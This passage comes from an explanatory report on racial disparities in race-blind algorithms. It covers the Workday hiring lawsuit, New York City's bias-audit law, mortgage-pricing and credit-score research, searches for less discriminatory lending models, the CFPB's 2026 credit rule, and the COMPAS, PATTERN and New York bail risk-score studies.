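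The judge in Mobley v. Workday dismissed the intent claims without leave to amend, but she wrote that Mobley could ask to restore them if evidence from the lawsuit revealed an intent to discriminate. News reports often say that she rejected these claims, but no court has decided whether Workday intended to discriminate. The company told Fortune (2025) that its tools are not trained to use or identify race. That is a strong answer to a claim of intent, but it does not settle a claim under the effects standard.

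For the effects claims, Lin pointed to the number of rejections and their timing. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied. That was enough at a stage when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, but it would be weak evidence at trial. The plaintiffs say that employers made about 27 million offers from 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, or one for every 13. If every application had the same independent chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But chances aren't equal or independent when the same résumé goes out each time. Because a platform this large will have many people of every race with 100 straight rejections, the plaintiffs need selection rates for groups.

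Lin also ruled that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if employers have handed it a job they would normally do, such as rejecting candidates. She described a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers don't know what it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor were exempt, nobody would be liable. In her view, a company that sells a spreadsheet is different because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire, even if an employer uses it to sort people by age.

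In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California's civil rights law because Workday designs and runs its tools there. The same order dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, which another plaintiff had tried to add without the court's permission, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Some reports could lead readers to mistake the dismissed claim for Mobley's own race claim, which continues.

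Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running record of the case, reports another ruling that may matter more to the evidence. In a decision reported on 1 June 2026, the court held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs can't see them. The plaintiffs have to estimate the disparity themselves, while the company may already have an estimate. Ogletree's advice to have lawyers direct such tests relies on this protection. In the most recent ruling, reported in July, the court refused Workday an early appeal on whether job applicants can bring effects claims under the federal age law.

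On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Workday opposed this on 10 November. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports its arguments that two different companies built the three features at issue and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and lack of response from 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not, and that their expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

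Comparing employers that use the Workday features with employers that don't would give strong evidence if the comparison used success rates. Most applications fail everywhere, so rejections at both kinds of employer are weak evidence about whether a feature added to them. If Black applicants' success rate relative to white applicants' were the same with and without the features, the effects claim would probably fail. If it dropped when an employer switched a feature on, Workday would have to show that the feature measures what the jobs require. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

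### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to commission an independent audit every year and publish the results. These must include the ratio of each racial group's selection rate to the highest group's, the kind of figure that Mobley's lawyers have to seek through litigation. Employers must also tell candidates that they use such a tool. The law doesn't require them to stop using a tool with a low ratio or to prove that it predicts performance, and the audits don't cover age or disability.

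Few audit results have appeared under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of some automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, since it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Nobody outside a firm can tell whether it is exempt or ignoring the law, so firms with favourable results are probably overrepresented in the published impact ratios.

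Enforcement of the law has been weak. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one that was not complying, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

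A firm may comply with the city's rules and still publish a ratio that does not reflect its racial disparity. For a tool that only gives scores, the rules require comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black candidates apply, and 500 from each group score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 140 of them are white, it interviews 14% of the white candidates and 6% of the Black candidates, a ratio of 0.43. The audit would also fail to detect the reversals that Gao and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, since a tool can change its answer for 15% of candidates when the name changes and still produce a ratio close to 1.

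## Evidence from lending

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most American mortgage lenders to report their applicants' race to the government, so researchers don't have to rely on audits published by firms, as they do when studying hiring tools in New York. Federal law has also kept race out of credit scoring for about fifty years. Mortgage records therefore give the best evidence of what happens to racial gaps under a long-standing race-blind rule.

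### Interest rates for borrowers of equal risk

When Black borrowers pay higher interest rates than white borrowers, lenders can attribute the gap to risks that researchers haven't measured. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) studies loans for which this explanation is weak. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two federally backed companies, buy mortgages from lenders and take on the risk of default. They charge lenders for that risk using a price table based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers in the same cell of the table pay different interest rates, something other than default risk must explain the difference.

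Black and Latino borrowers paid more than white borrowers of equal risk, both on these loans and on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The 2022 article estimates the extra cost at over $450 million a year. In a 2019 working paper, Bartlett and colleagues had estimated $765 million, with an extra 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on loans to buy a home and 3.6 on refinancing. On a $300,000 mortgage, 7.9 basis points come to about $237 in the first year.

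The working paper reported that the gap was 40% smaller at FinTech lenders, which take applications online and decide largely by algorithm. The published article, however, found that gaps at FinTech lenders were similar to those at other lenders on loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

One possible explanation in the working paper is that lenders charge more to people who are less likely to compare offers. A pricing algorithm could learn to do this without using race if it were trained to predict whether a customer accepts a quoted rate. The size of the overcharge is disputed. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called points, in return for a lower rate, and Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo found that differences in points offset the racial gap in rates on FHA loans. Where that holds, part of the rate gap reflects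 differences in when borrowers pay rather than in how much they pay.

### Who gains from a more flexible model

In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tarun Ramadorai and Ansgar Walther studied who would benefit if lenders replaced simple statistical models with machine learning. They trained both kinds of model on records of American mortgages and compared the default risks predicted for each borrower. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to gain from the change. In a simulated credit market, machine learning widened the differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups.

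The new model might have done this by inferring borrowers' race from other inputs, which the researchers call triangulation. It might also have fitted relationships that a simpler formula misses, which they call flexibility. They attribute most of the change to flexibility.

Suppose the risk of default depends only on income, in the same way for both groups. It is 12% in the low-income band and 3% in the middle and high bands, with equal numbers of borrowers in each band. A model that must fit a straight line to the bands will predict 10.5%, 6% and 1.5%. A flexible model will predict the true figures.

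| Income band | Borrowers in group A | Borrowers in group B | Straight-line prediction | Flexible prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 300 | 10.5% | 12% |
| Middle | 300 | 100 | 6% | 3% |
| High | 200 | 200 | 1.5% | 3% |
| Average for group A | | | 5.25% | 4.5% |
| Average for group B | | | 6.75% | 7.5% |

The gap between the groups' average predictions doubles, from 1.5 points to 3, when the flexible model replaces the linear one, although neither model uses race and income isn't acting as a proxy for it. The linear model understated the risk of low-income borrowers, and the flexible model corrects this.

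Talia Gillis calls judging a model by its inputs the "input fallacy". Her 2022 article of that name uses real mortgage applications with simulated defaults. Removing race from the inputs left most of the disparity in predicted risk in place. Her simulations also showed that intuition is a poor guide to which inputs are proxies for race. She finds that neither deleting proxies nor permitting only approved inputs is dependable, and recommends that regulators test the prices a model produces. Because she simulated the defaults, her results are better evidence of how disparities persist without race as an input than of how large this effect is in the real market.

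### Thin credit files

A credit score can be accurate for a group on average but unreliable for individuals within it. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked the anonymised credit records of 50 million Americans to property records and marketing data on their social and economic characteristics. They measured the risk of rejected mortgage applicants by whether those applicants repaid other debts, such as car loans.

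The study judged scores by AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repays. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUC of a widely used score was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for other applicants. For example, if it were 0.80 for other applicants, it would be about 0.74 for minority or low-income applicants.

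The race-blind rule could have caused the gap in accuracy, since it stops a lender from fitting a separate model for each group. Blattner and Nelson tested this by fitting separate models and by giving minority borrowers more weight in training. Neither change narrowed the gap much, even with machine learning and hundreds of inputs. Differences in credit files mattered more. Minority and low-income applicants more often had thin files, with few loans or only a few years of history. These differences, along with past defaults and the variety of people's loans, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default.

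Noise matters because a careful lender trusts a thin file less and moves its estimate towards the average applicant. If true risk varies around the average with variance V, and the record adds noise with variance N, the best estimate is

estimate = average + w × (record − average), where w = V / (V + N).

Suppose the average risk is 12% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated risk is below 10%. Two applicants have records that point to a risk of 6%. The first has a long file, and the noise in it has a standard deviation of 3 points, so w, the weight on the record, is 0.64 and the estimate is 8.2%. The second has a thin file, and the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large, so w is 0.27 and the estimate is 10.4%. The lender approves the first applicant and refuses the second. If the average risk were below the cut-off, noise would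 instead help some risky applicants with thin files get loans.

Blattner and Nelson's estimate of how much noisier credit scores are for minority mortgage applicants, measured by standard deviation, is 2.2. In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cuts the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals go to minority applicants whom lenders had been refusing by mistake. The simulation doesn't cover how to get better records for people who have borrowed little. Applicants whom lenders refuse also build less credit history, so the gap can persist even if no score uses race. Adding race to the scoring model would do little to fix this problem.

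### Automation without credit risk

The best evidence that automation narrows racial gaps comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small firms during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders made the loans and the federal government guaranteed them, so lenders chose whom to serve but bore almost no credit risk. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that Black-owned firms were about 12 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar firms to get their loan from a FinTech lender instead of a traditional bank. When small banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms, and the increase was larger in places with more racial animus. Automation made small loans cheaper to process, let banks reach firms far from their branches, and gave loan officers less discretion.

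Because of the guarantee, lenders had no reason to predict default, so biased labels and thin credit files had little chance to cause harm. The study is strong evidence that software can treat people more evenly than staff do, but much weaker evidence about a model that a lender trains on its past loans.

Software can also bring back the kind of bias that automation removed from these loans. Donald Bowen, McKay Price, Luke Stein and Ke Yang (2024) gave real mortgage applications to language models from three leading firms, varying only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher rates, especially on risky loans. Telling the models to be unbiased removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates. In hiring, the same instruction stopped working once Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, so lenders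 would be unwise to rely on it.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender that finds a gap in its own race-blind model can look for another race-blind model with a smaller one. It trains many models on the same loans, changing something arbitrary each time, such as the random sample of records or the random number that starts the training. It discards those that perform too much worse than the current model, and among the rest it picks the one with the smallest gap in approval rates. Race is needed only for that comparison. Four of 200 models might look like this:

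| Model | Accuracy | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90.0% | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| No. 17 | 90.1% | 71% | 49% | 22 |
| No. 58 | 89.6% | 68% | 58% | 10 |
| No. 143 | 87.5% | 66% | 62% | 4 |

The choice between models 58 and 143 depends on what counts as nearly equal performance, which the law doesn't define. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists common industry rules. Some lenders accept a model within one or two percentage points of the current one, or within its margin of statistical error, and they would choose model 58. Others accept any model that performs better than an earlier version of their system, so model 143 would qualify if last year's model was 87% accurate.

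*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on interviews with 35 people involved in fair lending, found that lenders have a minimum level of anti-discrimination practice that firms in other fields largely lack, but differ widely in how they test their models and search for alternatives.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about 4 million models on public data, including mortgage records, to measure how much such a search can reduce disparities. For a given dataset and model type, the disparity often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. The computing time for all the models cost about $165. However, they trained each model on a sample of only 3,000 records. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands or more, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained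 on that much data to differ less.

Hays and colleagues also answer lenders who complain that such a search could go on for ever. A lender can stop when the expected gain from training one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. If a lender has trained 60 models at random, the chance that the next one will beat them all is 1 in 61. If a new best model typically improves on the old one by half a percentage point, the expected gain is 0.5 ÷ 61, or less than a hundredth of a point. Their method calculates an upper limit on this gain without assuming how the models are distributed, and a lender could show that limit to a court. In their tests, about 60 models were enough to bring the gain down to hundredths of a percent.

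### What the search can miss

When a lender searches many models for the one with the smallest racial gap, the model that looks best does so partly by chance. If 60 models all have a true gap of 20 points, and the lender tests each on a separate sample of 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, chance alone will move each measured gap by about 2.2 points. The smallest of the 60 measured gaps will typically be about 15 points. The lender therefore has to measure the chosen model's gap again on applicants whose data it did not use in the search.

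In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) ran experiments with up to 100 candidates at a time. One task was to predict from census data who earns over $50,000 a year. In the table, utility is the share of qualified people a model selects minus the share of unqualified people it selects, with the second share multiplied by a weight.

| Type of model and source of variation | Change in gap, in points | Change in utility | How often the chosen model truly had the smallest gap |
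|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new training samples | −4.5 | −0.011 (could be chance) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, new training samples | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new random starts | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, new training samples | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |

On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that firms should have to search because better alternatives exist "in nearly all cases". These results support the duty to search more than they support that claim. The last column also matters in court, because a lender searching in good faith will often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Having tested and rejected such a model is therefore poor evidence of bad faith.

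Accuracy can also be a bad measure of what a lender needs. If a lender loses $9,000 on a default and earns $1,000 on a repaid loan, it makes the most money by approving anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 1,000), or 90%, which is the 10% cut-off in the earlier loan example. Suppose two models each make 100 mistakes on 1,000 applicants. One approves 20 people who default and refuses 80 who would have repaid, which costs the lender $260,000 in defaults and missed earnings. The other makes 50 mistakes of each kind, which costs $500,000. The models are equally accurate, but the second costs the lender $240,000 more.

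*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) counts a model as an alternative only if neither wrong approvals nor wrong denials become more common. Its method searches all linear models that meet this condition and either finds one with a smaller racial gap or proves that none exists. Random retraining cannot provide such a proof. The proof applies only to linear models and to the loans in the dataset. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds a statistical test that accounts for limited data. It requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each racial group, so a lender could not narrow the gap by making worse predictions about white applicants.

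Laufer and colleagues examined two reasons a lender might give for not using a less discriminatory model. The first is that finding the least discriminatory model is too hard for a computer. They prove that this is true in general, but also that a lender with full information could efficiently find a model very close to it. The second is that unequal repayment rates make a gap in approvals unavoidable. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 800 of 1,000 in group B would repay. A lender that could see the future would approve exactly those people. It could equalise approvals by refusing 100 of the applicants in group A who would repay, and still decide correctly for 95% of all applicants. Real models are so far from perfect foresight that this limit on accuracy rarely constrains them. But the calculation assumes the lender knows who will repay, so it doesn't prove that a lender could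 find a fair and accurate model with the inputs it has.

Claimants can also abuse hindsight. Once a model is in use, an opponent with the records can nearly always construct a rule that fits them better and shows a smaller racial gap, by tailoring it to those particular applicants. The court has no fresh data on which to test the rule. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to ask whether a proposed model could reasonably have been expected to perform well on new applicants, which numbers alone can't settle.

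### The federal credit rule of April 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) weakened the legal reason to make such searches when it published *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) on 22 April 2026. Regulation B had recognised an "effects test" for credit for almost fifty years. The new rule, effective 21 July, states that the Act does not provide for one. It prohibits neutral criteria only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. Age remains the only protected characteristic that a scoring system may use as a variable.

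The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statutes. Those on employment and housing forbid acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status or "otherwise make unavailable" a home, phrases the Supreme Court has treated as referring to effects, while the credit statute forbids only discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. Opponents replied that the section of the Fair Housing Act on home loans has no such phrase either, yet the Court allowed effects claims under it in 2015. The CFPB answered that this section is next to an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without effects claims.

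Opponents also relied on a 1976 Senate report under which courts should look at "the effects of a creditor's practices", with *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB gave the report little weight because Congress does not vote on committee reports. The report is still good evidence of what the law's drafters expected, and the statutory text is less clear than the CFPB makes it out to be. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the law allows effects claims. The few appeals courts that have considered the question either accepted such claims with little analysis or assumed they were available.

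Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, and many warned that it would leave automated models unchecked. The CFPB replied that intentional proxies remain illegal and that liability for disparate effects could burden developers whose models might expand credit. It also worried that lenders would adjust for race to avoid lawsuits. Some commenters argued that credit, unlike the New Haven promotions, isn't limited to a fixed number of places. They are partly right, because a lender can make additional loans, but switching models can still lead it to reject some white applicants it would otherwise have approved.

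The rule leaves lenders that run such a search in a less certain legal position because it covers proxies meant to advantage people as well as those meant to harm them. A lender that adds an input because it raises Black approvals could be accused of using such a proxy. The wording applies less clearly to choosing between two finished models, but the CFPB gave no assurance about that practice. Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions, but it declined to add guidance. Regulation B still lets lenders collect race data for formal self-tests.

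The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which had been one of the few lawful ways to consider race directly in lending.

| Complaint about a race-blind score | Home loan | Car loan, credit card or student loan |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody chose a proxy to exclude a racial group | credit and housing statutes | credit statute |
| The score has an unjustified unequal effect | housing statute | state law, or the credit statute if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |

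On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts. The suit challenges the removal of the effects test, the limits on special credit programmes and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging applicants, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing the plaintiffs. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute, so the CFPB's reading will count only as far as it persuades them.

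### State enforcement

States can act without waiting for that case, as they can in employment after the wider federal retreat. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported in September that California's legislature had passed a bill that would let the state step up enforcement of discrimination law in lending and housing. Consumer-protection law, which forbids practices whose harm to consumers outweighs their benefits, offers another route. *Algorithmic UDAP* suggests that regulators could apply this test by asking whether a less harmful model should replace the one in use.

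Massachusetts had already used consumer-protection and fair-lending law against a student-loan company. In July 2025 Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the state attorney general's claims about its automated underwriting. Its model used the average student-loan default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects. Like the district in the earlier example, the input makes an applicant's result depend on the record of the people around her. A lender could sincerely believe that it predicts default, so a claim of intentional discrimination would probably have failed. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for fair lending and keep controls over how it uses them.

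## Evidence from criminal justice

American courts use risk scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, and overestimating a defendant's risk can keep him in jail. The best-known of these scores, COMPAS, doesn't use race as an input, but journalists and its developer disagreed about whether it was biased, even though they relied on the same records.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, developed by Northpointe (now trading as equivant), rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. None of the 137 items on its questionnaire asks about race. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the items are not used to predict risk.

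*Machine Bias* (2016), an article by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, argued that the COMPAS recidivism score was biased against Black defendants. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) explained the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They checked whether people scored in Broward County, Florida, had reoffended within two years, and treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

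| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with a high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation on error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high score. Northpointe replied that about six in ten high-scoring defendants in each group reoffended, so a high score meant nearly the same thing for both. Other researchers defended the score because it was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

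*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) checked these claims using ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and found that both sides were factually correct. The score was approximately calibrated, and high scores were about equally reliable for both groups at any cut-off of 4 or above. Error rates differed between the groups at every cut-off, including 7, which some critics of ProPublica preferred.

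### Why both sides could be right

Four quantities describe how a score with a cut-off performs for one group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high score who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low score.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high score.

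As a share of the whole group, p(1 − FNR) people reoffend after a high score, and (1 − p) × FPR people have a high score but don't reoffend. PPV compares these two numbers, so the second divided by the first must equal (1 − PPV)/PPV. Solving for FPR gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false-negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ. For example, if PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in both groups, base rates of 0.5 and 0.3 give false-positive rates of 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40% and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 17%.

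| Out of 1,000 people | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders with a high score | 300 of 500 | 180 of 300 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |
| Share of high scorers who reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |

A court could equalise the false-positive rates by giving high scores to 280 non-reoffenders in the second group instead of 120. Only 39% of that group's high scorers would then reoffend, so a high score would indicate a different risk of reoffending in each group. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score never wrongly labels anyone high-risk.

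In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed and the model's positive predictive values were similar for both groups, some imbalance in its error rates was unavoidable, whether or not it used race.

Those base rates are too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced the problem to how the reporters built their dataset. They excluded non-reoffenders whom they couldn't follow for two years but kept reoffenders who had been scored just as late. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. It hardly changes the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it also lowers the positive predictive values, so high scores were less reliable than either side had reported.

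### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The identity shows that a court can't have both kinds of equality, but not which kind it should choose. Chouldechova argues that error rates matter when a high score leads to a harsher penalty. If a court holds high scorers for 30 days longer than everyone else, then among defendants who would never have reoffended, Black defendants serve an average of 13.5 extra days (45% of 30) and white defendants serve 6.9.

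Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel think that unequal error rates are a poor sign of unfairness, because they depend on the mix of risk levels in each group as well as on how a court treats people. Suppose a court knows every defendant's true risk of reoffending and detains anyone above 50%. Group A has 50 defendants with a 20% risk and 50 with a 70% risk. Group B has 80 with a 20% risk and 20 with a 70% risk. The court treats people with the same risk identically, but it detains 15 of the 55 people in group A who would not reoffend, a false-positive rate of 27%, and 6 of the 70 in group B, a rate of 9%.

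Group A's false-positive rate could fall without the court treating anyone more fairly. If police arrested another 50 low-risk people from group A for minor offences, and 40 of them were non-reoffenders whom the court released, the rate would fall from 27% to 16% (15 of 95).

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that error rates matter because a judge has to decide what to do about a defendant as well as what to believe. In her view, a score's PPV is relevant to belief, but the decision also requires weighing the harm of detaining someone needlessly against the harm of releasing someone who reoffends. She therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. In ProPublica's data, about 150 Black defendants were wrongly rated high-risk for every 100 wrongly rated low-risk, compared with about 75 for every 100 among white defendants.

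Hellman treats a difference in this ratio as a sign of possible unfairness, not proof. That caution is needed because even the court with perfect knowledge has unequal ratios, 15 to 10 in group A and 6 to 16 in group B. But Corbett-Davies and Goel's defence of a single cut-off depends on the risk estimates being right for both groups, and nobody observes a defendant's true risk.

### Arrests as labels

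A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but its records show only whether police rearrested past defendants. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in the first group and half of those in the second. The recorded reoffending rates are then 30% and 20%. A model trained on these records will rate the first group as riskier, and it can pass tests of calibration and positive predictive value because those tests use the same arrest records.

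Earlier patrol decisions can produce such a gap, as the simulations of predictive policing showed, but its direction and size vary by place. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compared speeding stops in ten cities with sensor data on how people actually drove. Areas with more non-white residents had more stops than driving behaviour explained in Mesa, Arizona, while in Houston the excess was in areas with more white residents. On average across the ten cities, the excess was in areas with more non-white residents, but this result was only just statistically significant. A developer therefore can't correct for biased arrests with one national adjustment.

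Predicting only violent crime would reduce the problem, as it does for patrol software, but violent crime is rare and therefore harder to predict. Larson and colleagues found that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime did so.

### Bail in New York

Courts also cannot observe how the defendants they detain would have behaved if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, dealt with this by comparing strict and lenient judges, since New York City assigns bail cases to judges more or less at random within each court and period.

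Suppose 30% of released defendants miss court or are rearrested when judges release 70% of their defendants, 33% when judges release 80%, and 36% when judges release 90%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 39% for all defendants, including those whom real judges detained. Arnold and colleagues made this estimate separately for Black and white defendants. They used the same method to estimate how many defendants an algorithm would recommend releasing who would then miss court or be rearrested. These estimates let them compare the algorithm's recommendations for Black and white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

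The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on defendants who had been released, using details of the current charge and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. They then set its cut-off to match the city's actual release rate of 73%.

| | Machine-learning model | Simpler regression model |
|---|---|---|
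| White–Black gap in recommended release, same behaviour if released | 7.9 points | 6.7 points |
| That gap as a share of the total racial gap | 76.0% | 73.6% |

The machine-learning model's recommendations had a total racial gap of 10.4 points. Most of that gap was between defendants who would have behaved alike, although the model was not given anyone's race.

Based on the published estimates, among defendants who would have missed court or been rearrested, the model recommended release for about 65% of white defendants (0.226 ÷ 0.346) and 49% of Black defendants (0.213 ÷ 0.436). Among those who would have done neither, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS centred on false positives, people wrongly rated high-risk. A test that looked only at false positives might have missed the clearer disparity in New York, which was extra leniency towards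 white defendants who would have missed court or been rearrested.

Missing outcomes affected the estimate less than one might expect. The estimated gap was 1.2 points smaller when Arnold and colleagues used only the defendants whom judges had released. Their method corrects for missing outcomes but not for biased policing, since a new arrest still counts as misconduct. It also classifies a gap as discrimination when the gap comes from applying one cut-off to accurate risk estimates, so Corbett-Davies and Goel could accept the figures without calling the gap discrimination.

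*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes about two thirds of the gap between white and Black defendants' pretrial release rates in New York City to the unequal effect of judges' decisions. It attributes the rest to differences in defendants' risk.

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) traced the algorithm's racial gap to its inputs, which differ systematically between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. They measured that difference and removed it, which eliminated the gap and made the predictions more accurate, but the method needs data on race while the model is being built. Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie have proposed a related correction.

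### The federal prison score

The First Step Act of 2018 relies on risk scores to allocate prison programmes and decide when some prisoners can leave. It mentions risk at least a hundred times, according to *Judging Risk*. The Justice Department built PATTERN to produce the scores, with separate models for men and women that do not use race. Prisoners with low scores can use credits from prison programmes to leave earlier, but most with high scores can't.

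In 2021, a review for the National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, found that some of PATTERN's general scores overpredicted reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners. Some of its scores for violent reoffending underpredicted it for Black prisoners. Where the general scores overpredicted, a Black prisoner was less likely to reoffend than a white prisoner with the same score. Northpointe could tell ProPublica that its scores meant roughly the same for both groups, but that defence isn't available for these general scores. If police are more likely to arrest Black people who reoffend than white people who do, the true overprediction is larger than the review could measure.

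### Scores compared with judges

A biased score might still be an improvement on the judges it advises. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors tested this in 2018 with New York bail cases. They took defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, and whose later behaviour was therefore known, and had an algorithm detain the riskiest until its release rate matched that of a stricter judge. Comparing the results with the stricter judge's, they estimated that the algorithm could cut misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more misconduct. The algorithm did not use race, and they found that the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities.

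Kleinberg and his co-authors compared the algorithm with judges, whereas Arnold and colleagues compared its treatment of Black and white defendants, so their results don't contradict each other. Most people in New York's jails were Black or Hispanic, so an algorithm that jailed far fewer people would keep many Black defendants out of jail. It could still recommend release more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who would behave the same way if released.

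The estimated gains also assume that judges follow the algorithm. Kentucky required its courts to use a risk score in 2011. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by early 2016, and that judges faced no oversight or penalty for ignoring the scores.

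The economist Alex Albright separated the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores. Kentucky had used some form of risk assessment since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, so the state was adding recommendations to predictions that judges already had. In borderline cases, a recommendation for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 50%. Albright suggests this happened because judges could point to the recommendation if a released defendant later committed a violent crime.

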